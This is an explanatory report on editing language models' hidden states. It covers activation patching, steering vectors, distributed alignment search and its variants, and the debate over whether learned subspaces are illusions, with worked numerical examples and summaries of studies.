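# Editing the hidden states of language models to isolate functions and insert operations

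## Hidden states, subspaces and the ways of changing them

A language model turns each piece of its input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises that vector in stages. Researchers call these vectors hidden states, or activations. Editing hidden states means changing them while the model runs, usually without changing its weights, and observing the effect on the output. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces one line of this work to 2018, when Giulianelli and colleagues used a classifier trained on hidden states to change a model's behaviour.

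This report covers two reasons researchers edit hidden states. One is to isolate the part of a state that carries a single function or variable, such as the country a question is about. The other is to insert an operation whose result the model then uses in its own computation.

### From tokens to hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up a starting vector for each token, typically with thousands of entries. This vector encodes little more than the token's identity. A stack of layers then adds information to it, and each layer has two components.

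Attention moves information between positions in the text. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a "query", a "key" and a "value" vector from the token's state. It then compares the query with the keys from that position and all earlier ones. The larger the dot product of the query and a key, the more of the corresponding value the head copies to the query's position.

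The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. It multiplies the state by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size. Barez and colleagues draw a rough distinction in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs transform features and retrieve facts.

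Neither component overwrites the state. Both add to it:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the hidden state of one token after layer l, aₗ is the output of attention in that layer and mₗ the output of the MLP. (The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step.) Applying it layer after layer gives

hₗ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₗ + mₗ)

so the state at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is the residual stream. It is the reason why edits can work at all: whatever a researcher adds at layer 10 stays in the sum, and every later layer can draw on it, at that position and, through attention, at later ones. Later layers can also cancel it.

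After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the final position by a fixed "unembedding" matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. To write a longer text, the model appends the chosen token to the input and runs again.

### Directions, subspaces and projections

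A direction in the space of hidden states is a vector u of length one. The dot product h·u measures how far the state h extends along u, and the vector (h·u)u is the projection of h onto u. Subtracting this projection from h leaves a vector perpendicular to u.

Suppose hidden states had only three entries, and take h = (2, 1, 5) and u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Then h·u = 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2, the projection of h onto u is 2u = (1.2, 1.6, 0), and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6, 5). If u represented whether a noun is singular or plural, the 2 would be the model's current value for that feature, and the remainder would hold everything else.

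A subspace is the set of all vectors formed by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. Two directions span a plane, for example. If the columns of a matrix U are k perpendicular unit vectors, then P = UUᵀ projects onto the subspace they span. Ph is the part of the hidden state h inside the subspace, and (I − P)h is the part outside it, where I is the identity matrix. The design of the residual stream gives no special role to its individual axes, so the directions that matter need not line up with single entries of the vector, and researchers have to search for them.

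The search rests on the linear representation hypothesis. Its strong form is that all the features a network uses correspond to directions in its hidden states, and its weak form is that some do. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples to the strong form. For example, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, two small language models, represent the days of the week in a circle. Because a circle lies in a plane, swapping the part of a hidden state in that plane could turn Monday into Thursday, but adding one fixed vector can't move every day to the next.

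The weak form, by contrast, is almost impossible to refute, because any feature that turns out not to be linear can be excluded from the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, one location in it, one feature and one dataset. They illustrate why the choice of feature matters with a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained to recover from its hidden states whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the classifiers instead had to identify whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent. The hidden states did encode the stones linearly, but by whose they were relative to the player to move, not by colour.

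Many methods assume linearity without testing it. Dropping that assumption also causes a problem, because Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted non-linear map can match any network to any algorithm. This is one of several reasons to doubt subspaces found by learning.

### Reading a state and changing it

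The Othello classifiers are probes. A probe is a small model, often a single matrix, that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states. High accuracy means that the states contain the information in a form the probe can extract, but not that the language model uses it. The information may be left over from an earlier step and unused by later layers, or the probe may rely on something correlated with the property, such as word frequency. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use. Only an intervention, a deliberate change to the state, provides evidence about use.

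In a simple example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers gave the company's model Claude the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and Claude answered 8. Using a method that links patterns in the hidden states to words, they found "spider" partway through the layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Reading the hidden states could not rule out that this pattern was a by-product of a computation elsewhere. But when the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the answer became 6, which showed that some later step had used the edited part as its input.

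The edits in the literature are mostly variations on three operations. In the formulas, h is the original state and h′ the edited one.

**Replacing a state.** The researcher discards h and puts another state h* in its place:

h′ = h*

Activation patching replaces all or part of a hidden state with values from another run of the model, or from another layer or position in the same run. Replacing the entire vector is called whole-state patching. It requires no training, so no learned component can supply the answer. But a state holds many pieces of information at once, so if the output changes, researchers cannot tell from a whole-state patch which of them was responsible.

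**Replacing the part in a subspace.** The researcher keeps everything outside the subspace and takes only the inside from the other state:

h′ = (I − P)h + Ph*

With the numbers above, let the second state be h* = (10, 0, 1). Its coordinate along u is 6, so the edited state is (0.8, −0.6, 5) + 6u = (4.4, 4.2, 5). The edited state matches the second state along u and the first state in every direction perpendicular to u. The spider edit is similar. According to the technical paper behind it, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, this kind of swap finds the state's coordinates along the vectors for two words, exchanges the two coordinates, and leaves the component perpendicular to both vectors unchanged.

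Replacing Ph* with zero deletes the part. If the model's performance drops, the deleted part probably mattered. If performance holds up, we can conclude less, because the model may have a redundant copy or another route to the same answer, as Barez and colleagues point out.

**Adding a vector.** The researcher leaves the state in place and shifts it:

h′ = h + αv

where the number α sets the strength. A common recipe for v is to average the hidden states over prompts that show some behaviour, average them again over prompts that do not, and subtract. A vector used in this way to make a behaviour more or less likely is a steering vector. Adding 3u to the example state gives (3.8, 3.4, 5) and raises its coordinate along u from 2 to 5. Had the coordinate been 10, the result would have been 13. The swap, in contrast, sets the coordinate to 6 whatever it was before. That makes addition a natural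 tool for "more of this" and a poor one for "exactly this value".

All three operations can produce a hidden state unlike any that the model forms by itself. When that happens, a changed answer shows that the edit had an effect, but not that the model normally works the way the edit suggests.

### What the edits should achieve

A functional subspace is a subspace that researchers propose carries one variable or function, so that changing the hidden state within it changes that variable or function and little else. An experiment can show the intended effect without showing that side effects are small, or the reverse.

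Edits also differ in how many tasks they affect. Anthropic asked Claude for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and applied the same edit from "France" to "China" in all four cases. The answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan, as one would expect if the four operations draw on one shared variable. A similar edit from "Spanish" to "French", made while Claude processed a Spanish passage, worked for only some tasks. Claude named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model evidently holds information about the language in more than one form, and the edit changed only one of them. Anyone who claims that a subspace "carries" a variable therefore needs to list the tasks for which it does so.

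A compositional operator is an operation inserted into a model's hidden states so that its result feeds the model's further computation. For example, a two-hop question might ask for the capital of the country where a landmark stands. It has the form g(f(x)), where f takes the landmark x to its country and g takes the country to its capital. An edit that supplied the country in a form the model's own layers could use to find the capital would be a compositional operator. A steering vector that makes answers more polite would not usually count, since it shifts the general tendency of the output. Two-hop questions are a standard test, partly because models often fail them while answering both single steps correctly, which researchers call the compositionality gap.

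Two hopes drive this research, and both are claims to test.

First, separated parts make multistep reasoning inspectable. If the country sits in a known subspace, one can look up which country the model represents there, then swap it to check that the answer depends on it. This works only if the model forms the intermediate result. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found that this varies by task. When Llama 3 (3B), a small open model, correctly gave the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite showed up in its middle layers, but when it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, the director usually did not show up at all. If a model goes straight from question to answer, there may be no intermediate result to inspect.

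The second hope is that correcting a faulty part, or supplying a missing one, makes reasoning more robust. This has some early support. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), a position paper, cites work in which steering a small number of internal features raised accuracy on reasoning tasks without any prompt to reason step by step. It adds that some such comparisons used unequal amounts of computation, so the steering may not account for all of the gain.

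"Robust" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others:

- **Accuracy**: the edited model gets more answers right on the task for which researchers designed the edit.
- **Stability under rewording**: the model gives the same answer when the question changes in form but not in content.
- **Transfer**: the improvement carries over to new tasks, for which nobody adjusted the edit.

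Even in unedited models, high accuracy on one set of problems can fail to carry over to others of the same kind. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multistep reasoning, describes models that solved arithmetic problems from a fixed template but whose accuracy collapsed when the premises came in random order. They had learned to treat operations such as subtraction as if order made no difference. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. Its accuracy was nearly perfect for numbers of the sizes in the training data but fell sharply for larger numbers. These models are old, but the same caution still applies when reading accuracy figures.

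The strongest current models solve long problems over several forward passes, writing out intermediate steps as they go. This practice, known as chain of thought, changes what the hidden states have to do. Each pass has a fixed number of layers. If a 32-layer model has identified the country only by layer 30, it has two layers left to find the capital. Once it has written the country down, the next pass takes that word as input and has all 32 layers to find the capital. Pan and colleagues report that the gains from chain of thought are largest in mathematics and symbolic logic, and often negligible for questions that mainly require knowledge.

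Hidden-state edits are therefore mostly meant to repair failures of reasoning within one forward pass, or failures in small open models whose internals researchers can freely change. Such failures still appear in recent work. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on perhaps the simplest two-hop question, which asks them to follow a link from one person to another and give the second person's birth year. Guessing would score 33.3%. With no distracting text in the prompt, transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and every other configuration stayed within five points of guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of the larger models' advantage.

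## Distributed alignment search: finding the subspace that carries one variable

A researcher has to find a subspace before replacing the part of a hidden state that lies in it. For "spider" and "ant", the search could start from word vectors, but most intermediate variables in a computation don't correspond to a word. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the subspace from the effects of swaps. The researcher specifies an algorithm that the network might be following, and an optimiser looks for directions along which a swap changes the network's output as that algorithm predicts.

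### Causal abstraction

DAS is based on the theory of causal abstraction, which treats both the network and the hypothesized algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with fixed rules for computing each variable from others, so one can set an intermediate variable to a new value and recompute everything that follows. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if its variables can be matched to parts of the network so that corresponding changes have corresponding effects. Agreement on ordinary inputs is not enough, because many different algorithms give the same answers.

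Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS with a tiny network that computes "p and q". The algorithm stores p in a variable V₁ and q in a variable V₂, and returns true if both are true. The network writes true as 1 and false as 0, and has two hidden neurons:

H₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

H₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

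The network answers "true" when H₁ + H₂ exceeds 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. However, H₁ does not correspond to V₁, although that is the obvious guess. When only q is true, giving V₁ the value it has when both are true changes the algorithm's answer from false to true. The matching change in the network sets H₁ to 0.60, so the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the answer stays false.

The network does implement the algorithm, but V₁ is spread over two neurons instead of being stored in H₁ alone. The hidden state is the input rotated by 20 degrees, so its coordinate along the direction (0.94, 0.34) is exactly p. Swapping that coordinate gives the state (0.60, 1.28), whose sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true". *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes activation patching, steering and several other techniques in the same terms.

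### The search, step by step

1. The researcher picks one variable of the algorithm, one layer and one token position.
2. The network runs on a base input and a source input. Call its hidden states at the chosen place b and s.
3. Let P be the matrix called U earlier, with k perpendicular unit columns, so that the projection is now PPᵀ. The subspace swap becomes h′ = b + PPᵀ(s − b), and the network finishes its forward pass from h′.
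4. The algorithm runs on the base input too, with the chosen variable set to the value it has for the source input. Its output y* is the target.
5. The loss is the cross-entropy, −log p(y* | h′), averaged over many pairs. Gradient descent changes P to lower it. The network's weights stay fixed.
6. On pairs kept out of training, the researcher counts how often the network's output after the swap equals y*. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

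Suppose b = (1, 2, 5), s = (4, 3, 0), and P has the single column (0.6, 0.8, 0). The difference s − b is (3, 1, −5), and its coordinate along the column is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. The edited state is therefore

h′ = (1, 2, 5) + 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.56, 4.08, 5)

The coordinate along the column has moved from 2.2 to 4.8, its value in s, and everything orthogonal to the column is unchanged. The third entry, for example, is still 5, although the source has 0 there. (LoReFT, a fine-tuning method, makes the same kind of edit but learns the new content instead of copying it from a source.)

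Training uses only the outputs that should follow from each swap, with no labels for the variable itself, so the choice of input pairs matters. If most swaps should leave the answer unchanged, a subspace with no influence on the output will score well. An IIA therefore means little unless it is compared with the score that chance or an inert subspace would get.

In their first experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, both equal or both unequal. The hypothesis had one variable for each pair. DAS found subspaces with 100% IIA in the first layer, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%. Both scores are on the training pairs, and the DAS score is the best of three runs.

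A second experiment shows that a subspace can score perfectly for a variable without representing the variable itself. It used BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs from it by one word. DAS again reached 100%, this time for a variable recording whether the first word entails the second, as "taxi" entails "car". But searching inside that subspace, the researchers could split it into representations of the two words with an IIA of 97 to 98%. The subspace held the two words, but not yet the relation between them. The same test on the equality network reached only about 51%, so that network's subspace did seem to hold the relation itself.

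### Learning the size as well

In plain DAS the researcher has to choose k. For a state with 1,024 entries, trying every size would mean 1,024 searches. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this step with Boundless DAS, which learns a rotation R of the whole space together with a mask m:

h′ = Rᵀ[(1 − m) ∘ Rb + m ∘ Rs]

Here ∘ multiplies entry by entry, and m has one number between 0 and 1 for each rotated coordinate. Where m is 1 the value comes from the source, and where it is 0 it comes from the base. Two learned boundaries, l and r, determine the mask:

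mₖ = σ((k − l)/β) · σ((r − k)/β)

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. While the temperature β is high, the edges of the mask are blurred, so gradient descent can move the boundaries. The researchers gradually lower β during training until each coordinate is almost entirely included or excluded, then round the mask to zeros and ones for the final evaluation.

They applied this to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, prompted to output whether a price lay between two bounds. They wrote four algorithms that solve the task. One checks the lower bound as a separate variable, another checks both bounds, a third measures the distance from the midpoint, and the last treats the price bracket as one unit.

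| Algorithm | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound checked | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both bounds checked | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Distance from midpoint | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket as one unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly, so the first two algorithms did about as well as one could expect. The last two did little better than a random rotation. When the search succeeded, each variable took up only 5 to 10% of the space.

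Testing the learned rotations on cases the search had not seen gives better evidence. A rotation learned for prices between $5.49 and $8.49 scored 0.95 on the bracket from $2.51 to $5.51, and rotations also transferred to prompts with irrelevant text in front or with "True" and "False" as the answers. As a control, Wu and colleagues ran the search on a model of the same design with random weights. The search scored up to 69% there, close to the 66% from always giving the most common answer, and fell to 0% on all the transfer tests.

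These controls do not rule out the subspace illusion, in which a swap works through directions that the network does not normally use. A failed search also does not prove that a variable is missing, because the network may represent it non-linearly or researchers may not have thought of the right algorithm.

### Base-10 addition behind months and weekdays

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" with 82% accuracy for offsets of up to a year. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used DAS to test whether the model finds the answer by moving around the circle in which it represents months, and found that it does ordinary addition first.

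They trained separate subspaces for the starting month, the offset and the answer, and did the same for weekdays, hours and plain sums. The subspaces had only 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours and sums. In a typical test, the base question is which month comes two months after April, and the source question is which comes six months after October. Swapping in the source's starting month should change the answer to December, two months after October. At the last token, swaps of the starting value or the offset worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP of layer 18. Just after it, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while swaps of the answer began to work. This suggests that the MLP combines the two inputs.

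The evidence so far would also fit addition around a circle. Swaps between tasks distinguish the two accounts. When the researchers copied the answer part of the state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, the month you reach by counting to 14 and wrapping around. Such swaps succeeded at least 40% of the time in all three cyclic tasks, and for months they succeeded about as often as the unedited model answers correctly. In the opposite direction, the state from "six months after August" made the model answer an addition prompt with 14. Swaps in this direction worked in over 60% of cases, if we include those where the model oddly output the sum plus 100, and they never made the model output a month.

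The subspaces were not trained on these cross-task swaps, so the swaps are much stronger evidence than the 95% figure. They also explain some of the model's mistakes. When the model got a month question wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, the swap into addition still produced the correct sum (here, 30) 63% of the time. In those cases the model added correctly but made an error converting the sum to a month.

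Feucht and colleagues then searched the layer-18 MLP for neurons whose output falls largely inside the answer subspace for addition, and found 28, about 0.2% of that MLP. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the others in that MLP left it at 86%. Each of the 28 responds periodically to the sum, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit base-10 numbers rather than a cycle of 12 or 7. The researchers studied only this one model and only questions that count forwards, and they did not work out how the model gets from 14 to February.

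### Comparing 110 centimetres with 1.2 metres

A model could decide which of two quantities is larger by converting both to a common unit, or by comparing the numbers and the units separately and combining the results. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested these possibilities on open Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

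On a base-10 logarithmic scale, 110 is about 1.96 above 1.2, and a centimetre is 2 below a metre. These differences sum to −0.04, so 1.2 metres is slightly longer than 110 centimetres. The models were accurate when this sum was far from zero and much less accurate when it was close to zero.

In the DAS experiment, each base question had two sources. One supplied the difference between the numbers and the other supplied the difference between the units, each through a subspace of 512 dimensions. The researchers trained on 20,000 interventions and tested on 1,000 others. The answer should have changed in half of them, so chance was 50%. The researchers also tested three alternative sets of variables with the same total of 1,024 dimensions: (1) the two quantities on a common scale, (2) the two numbers and two units as four separate variables, and (3) the number difference with the two units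 kept separate. All three alternatives scored above chance, but the number and unit differences had the highest IIA at every layer reported, including when the total varied from 256 to 2,048 dimensions.

This supports the claim that the models hold the two differences as variables, but it does not by itself justify the word "heuristics" in the title. The two differences add up to the exact answer on the log scale, so a model that computed both precisely and added them would never make a mistake. The evidence for heuristics comes from a separate regression, in which Sasaki and colleagues predicted how strongly Qwen3-4B preferred one answer. For close comparisons of metric lengths, the exact sum explained 2% of the variation and the two exact differences explained 6%. Two much cruder predictors, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. The results suggest that the models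 track the right variables but rely mostly on their signs.

### A failed search for the carry

Column addition has a hidden variable, the 1 carried from one column to the next. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for this variable in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which writes out its working. Dalton compared the model after training on example answers with the final version after reinforcement learning.

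For a strict test, Dalton paired four-digit problems so that swapping the carry into the tens or hundreds column should change exactly one digit of the answer. Dalton trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 pairs, used another 256 to choose the layer, position and training run, and held out 64.

| | After example answers | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions in the learned region (of 4,096) | 2,137 | 2,102 |
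| IIA on the 256 tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| IIA on the 64 held-out pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Held-out pairs with all other digits intact | 62.5% | 90.3% |

On the held-out pairs, the swap produced the predicted answer once in the first version and eight times in the final one. The learned regions took up about half the space, while Alpaca's variables had needed at most a tenth. Swapping a region that large will transfer much besides the carry, and even so the carry did not transfer reliably.

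The states contain some information about the carry. At the end of the prompt, linear probes identified the incoming carry with 71 to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Yet pushing a state along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing it along random directions. Dalton also tried whole-state patching, replacing the states of eight consecutive tokens at layer 27, but this did not produce the full predicted answer in any of 64 pairs. Since whole-state patching involves no learning, poor training of DAS cannot fully explain the failures.

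Dalton leaves open whether the model spreads the carry over many tokens, represents it non-linearly, or doesn't use a carry in the textbook sense, and whether the edits were in the wrong places. Another possibility is that the model gets the carry from its written working. Once it has written "carry over 1", it can use that text when predicting later tokens, and an edit to a few hidden states leaves the other copies of the carry unchanged. Consistent with this, blocking attention to statements about carries changed the final model's later predictions more than blocking attention to random passages did.

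### Finding the inputs on which an abstraction holds

Most searches end between these extremes, with an IIA of perhaps 70 or 80%. Such a score could mean that the abstraction is roughly right everywhere, or exactly right for some inputs and wrong for the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to tell these apart. It has four steps:

1. Keep only inputs that the model answers correctly.
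2. Find a candidate subspace or state with DAS or patching.
3. Test the inputs in pairs and draw a graph. Two inputs get a link if swaps in both directions give the predicted results. Then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the possible links exist. These groups are the "buckets".
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, and check that the abstraction holds for the new inputs it selects.

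They first tried it on a small model, GPT-2, fine-tuned to compute (A and B) or C. A search for the final answer found a subspace in layer 7 with an IIA of about 0.78. This happened because "A and B" was always false in the main bucket, so the answer there always equaled C, and a subspace that carried only C looked as if it carried the answer. Adding "A and B" to the algorithm as a separate variable and repeating the procedure recovered the whole formula and ruled out the logically equivalent form (A or C) and (B or C).

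In a second case, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, answered a question about one of ten short statements describing who filled what with which drink. The hypothesis was that the model looks up the answer by the statement's position in the list, but only 24% of all pairs were consistent with this. The good bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, and the hypothesis failed for those in the middle. For new inputs, a classifier given only the position selected a group with 90% IIA. A classifier given features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each hidden state as a few active features out of many, selected a group with 98% IIA.

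High scores inside a bucket can be misleading, though, as the third case shows. Li and colleagues trained a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B to carry the language of a city while leaving its country, continent and other attributes alone. Its IIA was only 14.3% overall, but about 98% within some buckets of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities. Within such a bucket, base and source have the same language, so a swap should change nothing, and a subspace with no influence would score just as high. They therefore treat the buckets as evidence that the subspace fails to represent language in general. Their method also needs a hypothesis to start from, and they have tried it mainly on hypotheses with a single variable.

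### Splitting the whole space without labels

DAS can only find variables that someone has thought of. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) introduces neighbor distance minimization, which uses only the hidden states to divide the entire space into subspaces at once.

It relies on many features being mutually exclusive. For example, the previous word cannot be both "the" and "under". A model can therefore put all the values of one variable into a single subspace and give independent variables perpendicular subspaces. Imagine a three-dimensional space in which one variable points along one of three arrows in the horizontal plane and another points up or down. Every hidden state is the sum of one value of each variable. The states fall on three lines when projected onto the horizontal plane, so each has a close neighbour.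 They are more scattered when projected onto a vertical plane that mixes the two variables, and neighbours are further apart.

The method uses this distance as its loss. It rotates all N states, cuts the rotated coordinates into blocks, and finds for each state n and block s the nearest other state m within that block:

loss = (1/N) Σₛ Σₙ minₘ dist(ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾, ĥₘ⁽ˢ⁾)

Gradient descent changes the rotation to lower the total. The blocks start small and equal in size. During training, the method estimates how much information each pair of blocks shares and merges the pair if the estimate is above a threshold.

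To evaluate neighbor distance minimization on GPT-2 Small, the researchers took five pieces of information that earlier studies had already located, such as the previous token in layer 4. They swapped one subspace at a time and used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effect was. A value near 1 means that one subspace accounts for almost all of the effect, and they considered anything above 0.6 satisfactory. Neighbor distance minimization averaged 0.71, against 0.56 for the best alternative, which grouped features from a sparse autoencoder, and 0.21 for a random rotation. Before adjustment for subspace size, however, the autoencoder method did better on two of the five tests. The researchers also used these tests to choose their settings, so 0.71 is probably slightly too high.

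In larger models, the researchers studied conflicts between stored knowledge and the prompt. A prompt might state that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then ask for his field. Without edits, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the prompt's answer about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced the values in one 256-dimensional subspace with those from a prompt about an invented person, about whom the model had no stored knowledge, it gave the prompt's answer every time. Using the same subspace to interfere with what the prompt said about Planck had no such effect, but a separate subspace of 64 dimensions did respond to that interference. Gemma-2-2B showed a similar separation.

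Huang and Hahn acknowledge that their division is too coarse. The blocks start at 32 dimensions or more and can only grow, so a variable with few possible values, such as sentiment, may share its block with others. Some of the smaller subspaces had no clear meaning. DAS found 8-dimensional subspaces for months and weekdays in Llama, a quarter the size of the smallest block.

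## Tests of whether a learned subspace belongs to the network

DAS finds the subspace whose swaps produce outputs closest to those the researcher specified. The network may use that subspace in its ordinary computation, or the swap itself may create the effect. Since 2023, researchers have raised this concern about the learned direction, the flexibility of the map, the states that swaps produce, and the training objective.

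### A swap that opens an unused path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, started from two conditions that a swap along a direction v must meet to work. The two runs must differ along v, and moving the state along v must be able to change the output. A direction can meet both conditions by combining two directions that each meet only one. The first is disconnected, meaning that inputs change the state along it but no later step responds. The second is dormant, meaning that later steps would respond to a change along it but inputs never cause one.

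Their example is a network with three hidden neurons that copies a number x from input to output:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first neuron is disconnected, because its output weight is 0. The second is dormant, because it is 0 for every input. The third passes the input to the output. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Replacing the third neuron's base value with its source value gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected.

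Now swap along v = (0.707, 0.707, 0), which lies halfway between the first two neurons. The states differ by (4, 0, 4), and the coordinate of this difference along v is 2.83. The edited state is

h′ = (1, 0, 1) + 2.83 × (0.707, 0.707, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 again, although the third neuron still holds 1. The swap took a difference from the disconnected neuron and pushed half of it into the dormant one. Judged by outputs alone, v would have an IIA of 100%.

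Makelov and colleagues concede that in such a small network, the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" depend on the choice of axes. The hidden layer can be rotated so that v becomes the direction that carries the number and the other two axes become the disconnected and dormant pair. In a transformer, the same kind of rotation would have to mix the activations inside an MLP with the residual stream that bypasses it, and the two have different roles in the network.

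### The case in GPT-2

When a sentence introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 Small continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write into the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this information to copy the other name. The layer 8 MLP sits between these two groups of heads and contributes almost nothing to the task.

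Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction for name order inside that MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's log-odds preference for the correct name. A drop above 100% means the patched model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What the patch replaces | Drop in log odds | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
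| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying everything in the MLP made the model slightly more confident in the correct name, but copying a single direction removed almost half of its preference for that name. The MLP's last matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions inside the MLP have no effect on later computation. Removing the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions eliminated most of its effect.

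The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the corresponding test. It was also close (cosine similarity 0.78) to the direction to which the later heads' attention is most sensitive. The researchers consider it faithful to the model's computation.

The test of the MLP direction used new names, objects and templates, so overfitting to particular sentences does not explain the result. DAS found an even stronger direction after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is the best evidence that the network did not learn the original one. The researchers expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two communicating components, and they recommend searching in the residual stream, which all information at a position has to pass through.

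Their account is also relevant to ROME, a model-editing technique that changes a stored fact by altering one MLP matrix. ROME can succeed in layers where the model does not seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate ROME's edits with an edit along one direction, and that edit stopped working when they removed its disconnected part.

### The reply: a discovery or an illusion?

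Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a faithful direction can also have a disconnected part, because hidden states can naturally vary along dimensions that later weights ignore.

To show this, they apply the removal test to the third neuron of the toy network. Its connected part is the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a patch along it gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject a direction that both sides accept. But this vector has a length of 0.45, and the swap formula requires a length of one. A patch along the rescaled vector, (0, 0.894, 0.447), gives 5 again, although the reply says that rescaling would strengthen the objection. The connected part of the illusory direction lies on the same line, so both directions pass the removal test.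 The test therefore can't be used to distinguish them in this network, but the general argument doesn't depend on this example.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the GPT-2 result is stronger. The model solves 91.6% of the prompts, and they regard a patch that flips 4.2% of answers as a failed search. They add that the log-odds measure can drop by 50% when the probability of the correct name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. GPT-2's initial preference was far from this near-even example, though. It favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% drop in log-odds brings this to roughly 6 or 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that a consistent shift of this size matters even when the answer stays the same, because several components often share a signal.

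The reply also criticizes the original study's factual recall experiment, which trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Success in this test shows only that some direction can make the model return the source's answer.

The two groups largely agree about where GPT-2 represents name order. In their own DAS runs, Wu and colleagues reached an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. The groups disagree about how to interpret effects that a swap can produce but a normal run does not. Wu and colleagues would treat such an effect, if well supported, as a discovery about the network's latent structure. That is reasonable if the question is what someone can make a network do, but a claim that the network itself uses the subspace also needs evidence from normal runs.

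### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

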